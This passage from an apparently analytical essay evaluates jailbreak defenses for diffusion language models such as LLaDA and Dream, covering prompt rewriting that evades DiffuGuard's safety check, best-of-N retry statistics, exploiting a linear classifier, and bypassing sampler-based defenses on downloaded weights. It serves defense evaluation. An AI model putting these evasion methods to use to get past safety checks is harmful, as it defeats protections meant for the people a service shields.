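On LLaDA, the reminder alone had reduced ASR under ordinary PAD to 30.6%. If the rewritten prompts had only kept the check from firing, ASR should have risen to about that level. It rose to 65.6%, so the rewriting must have weakened the reminder too, even though o3-mini's stated goal was only to lower the check's score. Making a prompt look less like an attack, which lowers that score, may also make the model less likely to apply the safety instruction.

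The check is easier to assess on Dream, because the reminder hardly affects PAD there (98.7% of attacks succeeded with the reminder alone). If flagged attacks succeed 37.3% of the time, as in the ordinary test, and unflagged ones succeed at the undefended rate of 98.3%, then an overall rate of 84.6% means that the check missed about 78% of the rewritten prompts. The same calculation gives a miss rate of about half for gradient optimization. These estimates are rough, because the repair may work better or worse on altered prompts, but they suggest that the attacks on Dream succeeded mainly by avoiding the check.

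### Asking five times

The five-sample test shows how much of DiffuGuard's protection depends on luck. If each sample had an independent chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* samples would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* at 24.4% and five samples, this gives 75%. Li and colleagues measured 36.0%. For Dream, the formula gives 90%, and they measured 40.4%. The samples were therefore far from independent. Five answers to the same prompt mostly turned out the same way, so success depended mainly on the prompt. (The ordinary test used only a temperature of 0.5, but temperature has little effect on which tokens LLaDA commits, so the comparison is still reasonable.)

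One mix of prompts that fits both LLaDA figures has 12% on which the attack always succeeds, 25% on which it succeeds half the time and 63% on which it never succeeds. A single try would then succeed on about 24.5% of prompts, and at least one of five tries would succeed on about 36.2%.

It is tempting to conclude that retrying hardly helps, but five tries are a poor guide to a hundred. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each prompt has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1, some of which put most prompts close to one end or the other. For a large number of tries *N*, their model gives approximately

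ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Here α and β set the shape of the curve, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means the ASR rises slowly with extra tries. Fitting the exact version of this model to LLaDA's two figures gives an α of about 0.10 and a β of about 0.30, which predicts an ASR of 52% after 100 tries. The simpler mix above fits the same two figures but predicts only 37%, because 63% of its prompts never succeed. Li and colleagues' data don't show which model is more accurate.

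### What this means for randomness

DiffuGuard uses random numbers to choose which tokens to commit first and which 90% of a flagged block to re-mask. Under PAD, these choices seem to have little effect on whether an answer is harmful, since five draws would otherwise have produced many more successful attacks. This agrees with the ablation, in which random commitment alone barely helped against PAD. Most of the protection came from the reminder, the check and the repair, and the repair's outcome apparently didn't depend much on which tokens it kept.

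A defense that did depend on luck would be vulnerable to repeated attempts. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* and pointed out that an attacker can resubmit the same input until it gets through. If a random defense stops an attack 90% of the time, it stops all of five independent attempts only 59% of the time. A deterministic defense that stops the attack once will stop every exact repeat.

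They also made three random defenses deterministic by fixing the random numbers, and the defenses kept most or all of their strength. The largest loss was for a method that uses a diffusion model to clean up images. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Rotating among three fixed patterns matched fresh noise. Randomness can therefore have some value against an attacker who optimizes an input, even if it mostly helps an attacker who retries.

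Li and colleagues didn't repeat their five-sample attack on WildJailbreak, which would be the most important test of DiffuGuard's random order. The random order accounts for the defense's entire benefit on that benchmark, but it lowered LLaDA's ASR by only 3 points on a single try. Under PAD, five samples raised the defended ASR by 11.5 points, and a rise of 3 points on WildJailbreak would return it to the undefended single-try rate. The undefended model's ASR might also rise with retries, so the defense could still help. But the standard commitment rule gives fairly similar answers each time, while the random order deliberately varies them, so retries could plausibly raise the defended model's ASR more.

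An operator could reduce this risk by computing the random numbers from the prompt, so that an identical prompt always gets an identical answer. Any change in wording would still produce new random numbers. Limiting how often a user can repeat a flagged request would help against both identical and reworded prompts.

### Parts that nobody has attacked

Lee and colleagues report no adaptive test of their defense. They used HarmBench's role-play text unmodified, ran DIJA with its default settings, and generated the PAP prompts with a single persuasion technique. They repeated every experiment three times but averaged the runs and didn't count how many requests succeeded at least once.

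The table lists the parts of both systems, what each part's effect depends on, and whether either team attacked it directly.

| Part | Its effect depends on | Direct adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuGuard's random order | Fresh random numbers and the model's confidence | Five samples per prompt |
| DiffuGuard's check | The prompt | Gradient optimization, rewriting |
| DiffuGuard's repair | The remaining tokens and the attacker's template | None |
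| Lee and colleagues' steering | Hidden states during generation | None |
| Lee and colleagues' classifier | Hidden states of the first block | None |
| Lee and colleagues' re-masking | The part of the prompt that survives | None |

DiffuGuard's check is probably the easiest of these for an attacker to study, because its score depends only on the prompt and anyone with a copy of the model can calculate it without generating an answer. Lee and colleagues' classifier reads text that the model has written, which an attacker controls only indirectly. To evade it, the attacker would need a prompt that produces a first block the classifier scores as safe but a harmful answer overall, and those goals may conflict.

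On the other hand, the classifier is a simple linear formula, so if an operator uses a published version, an attacker can work out exactly how its score responds to a change in the hidden states. The low threshold on LLaDA makes the classifier harder to get past, but the attacker can still do this calculation.

Almost everything else in both systems also depends on the detector. If DiffuGuard's check misses an attack, the repair never runs. If Lee and colleagues' classifier misses one, only the steering remains, and steering alone did almost nothing against DIJA on LLaDA. An attacker who could reliably evade the classifier would therefore face little further resistance. The 63.4% that Lee and colleagues report for the full system is a lower limit on an adaptive attacker's success in the same setup, since that attacker could always use ordinary DIJA.

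Experience with other defenses suggests that the gap could be large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models with attacks adapted to each one, and most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. One of the 12 was RPO, which adds an optimized safety text to the prompt. In Hazimeh and colleagues' more recent tests on Dream, RPO reduced the success rate of PAIR from 96.1% to 1.1%. A defense can therefore stop an existing attack almost every time and still fail against one adapted to it. The same caution applies to Hazimeh and colleagues' own detector, ReFuse, because they tested it only on attacks that predate it.

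Adaptive attacks can also defeat defenses trained into the model. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *MaskForge* that A2D, which trains a model to end harmful answers early, stopped few of their adaptive attacks on Dream.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Hazimeh and colleagues describe the setting in which defenses that act during generation make the most sense. The defender hosts a model with fixed weights and can read its hidden states, while the attacker can only send prompts. DiffuGuard and the system from Lee and colleagues both suit this setting because the defender runs the sampler on its own servers, so every request has to go through the defense.

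Neither defense protects downloaded weights, because the user can run the model without the modified sampler or the classifier. Publishing the defense with the weights would help users who want a safer model, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wants harmful answers.

A trained defense stays in the weights, but an attacker who controls the sampler still has an advantage. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026) provides evidence that such an attacker can exploit the model by reopening refusals it has already committed to, and that A2D made the model more vulnerable to this than it was without a defense.

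An operator that hosts the model can also limit retries, suspend accounts, change the detector without notice and keep its scores private. Secrecy helps less if the service runs an open model such as LLaDA with a published defense, because an attacker can download the same model, test prompts on it privately and send only the ones that work. If the model is closed, the attacker has to infer what the detector does from the service's answers. Li and colleagues' optimized attacks needed the Safety Divergence score, which a sensible service wouldn't reveal, so their results are more relevant to attacks on a hosted open model than on a closed one.

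Public evidence is most limited for closed models. *Re-Mask and Redirect* reports that, as of April 2026, Gemini Diffusion was available only as a waitlisted demo, and the developer of Mercury 2, a commercial model, had published no details of its safety training. Outside researchers have therefore tested these defenses mainly on open models, whose users can turn them off. Users of a closed service couldn't turn them off, but outsiders may not know whether the operator uses any.

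### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would attack the whole system at once. Li and colleagues' optimized attacks were designed only to lower the check's score. A real attacker wants the final answer to be harmful even after the reminder, the random order, the check and the repair, so the test should optimize for that. It should also run the same attacks against the reminder alone and DiffuGuard alone, because the adaptive results for LLaDA don't show how much of the remaining 33 points of protection comes from DiffuGuard.

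Researchers should report how much effort the attacker spent. Li and colleagues don't say how many optimization steps or rounds of rewriting they used, so 65.6% could be close to the most that rewriting can achieve, or it could be the point where they stopped. Budgets vary widely between attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks on autoregressive models, GCG could try up to 128,000 candidate strings (250 steps of 512 candidates), while PAIR could get at most nine answers from the target model per request.

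The budget can also change which attack looks stronger. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack had an ASR 32 points higher than DeepInception, which uses nested fictional scenes. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, which also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, its ASR was 50 points lower than DeepInception's. A defense tested against only one of these attacks, or with only one budget, could look much better or worse than it is.

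Results should include the attack's success rate within *k* tries, for several values of *k*, with and without the defense. A single-try rate of zero can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each plainly worded request once and got no harmful answers by their stricter judge's count, but half of the same requests produced at least one in their 100-sample test. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth. The ranking of two defenses could also change, particularly if one relies on randomness.

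More tries also require a more accurate judge, because one wrongly flagged answer is enough to count a request as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, then after 100 tries per request it will count about 63% of fully defended requests as successful attacks. Researchers would need to check a sample of the apparent successes by hand, especially for requests where only one answer in a hundred was flagged.

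The judge should also measure whether an answer is useful to the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 answers that the model Vicuna gave in their translation attack. In 31 of them, the model only translated the request back into English, which a keyword judge would count as a success.

StrongREJECT's published scoring method addresses this by combining its three ratings into one number:

score = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

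Here *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while *s* and *c* rate how specific and convincing the answer is. A refusal scores 0 regardless of the other ratings. A vague answer rated 2 on both scores 0.25, and a detailed one rated 4 on both scores 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success.

This kind of score would be especially useful for DiffuGuard on Dream, where Lee and colleagues found that most answers under attack were broken. Unreadable text that isn't a refusal should get the lowest rating for both specificity and persuasiveness, and so score 0. Publishing these scores with a sample of the answers could show whether the 84.6% of rewritten attacks that succeeded gave the attacker usable instructions or mostly noise.
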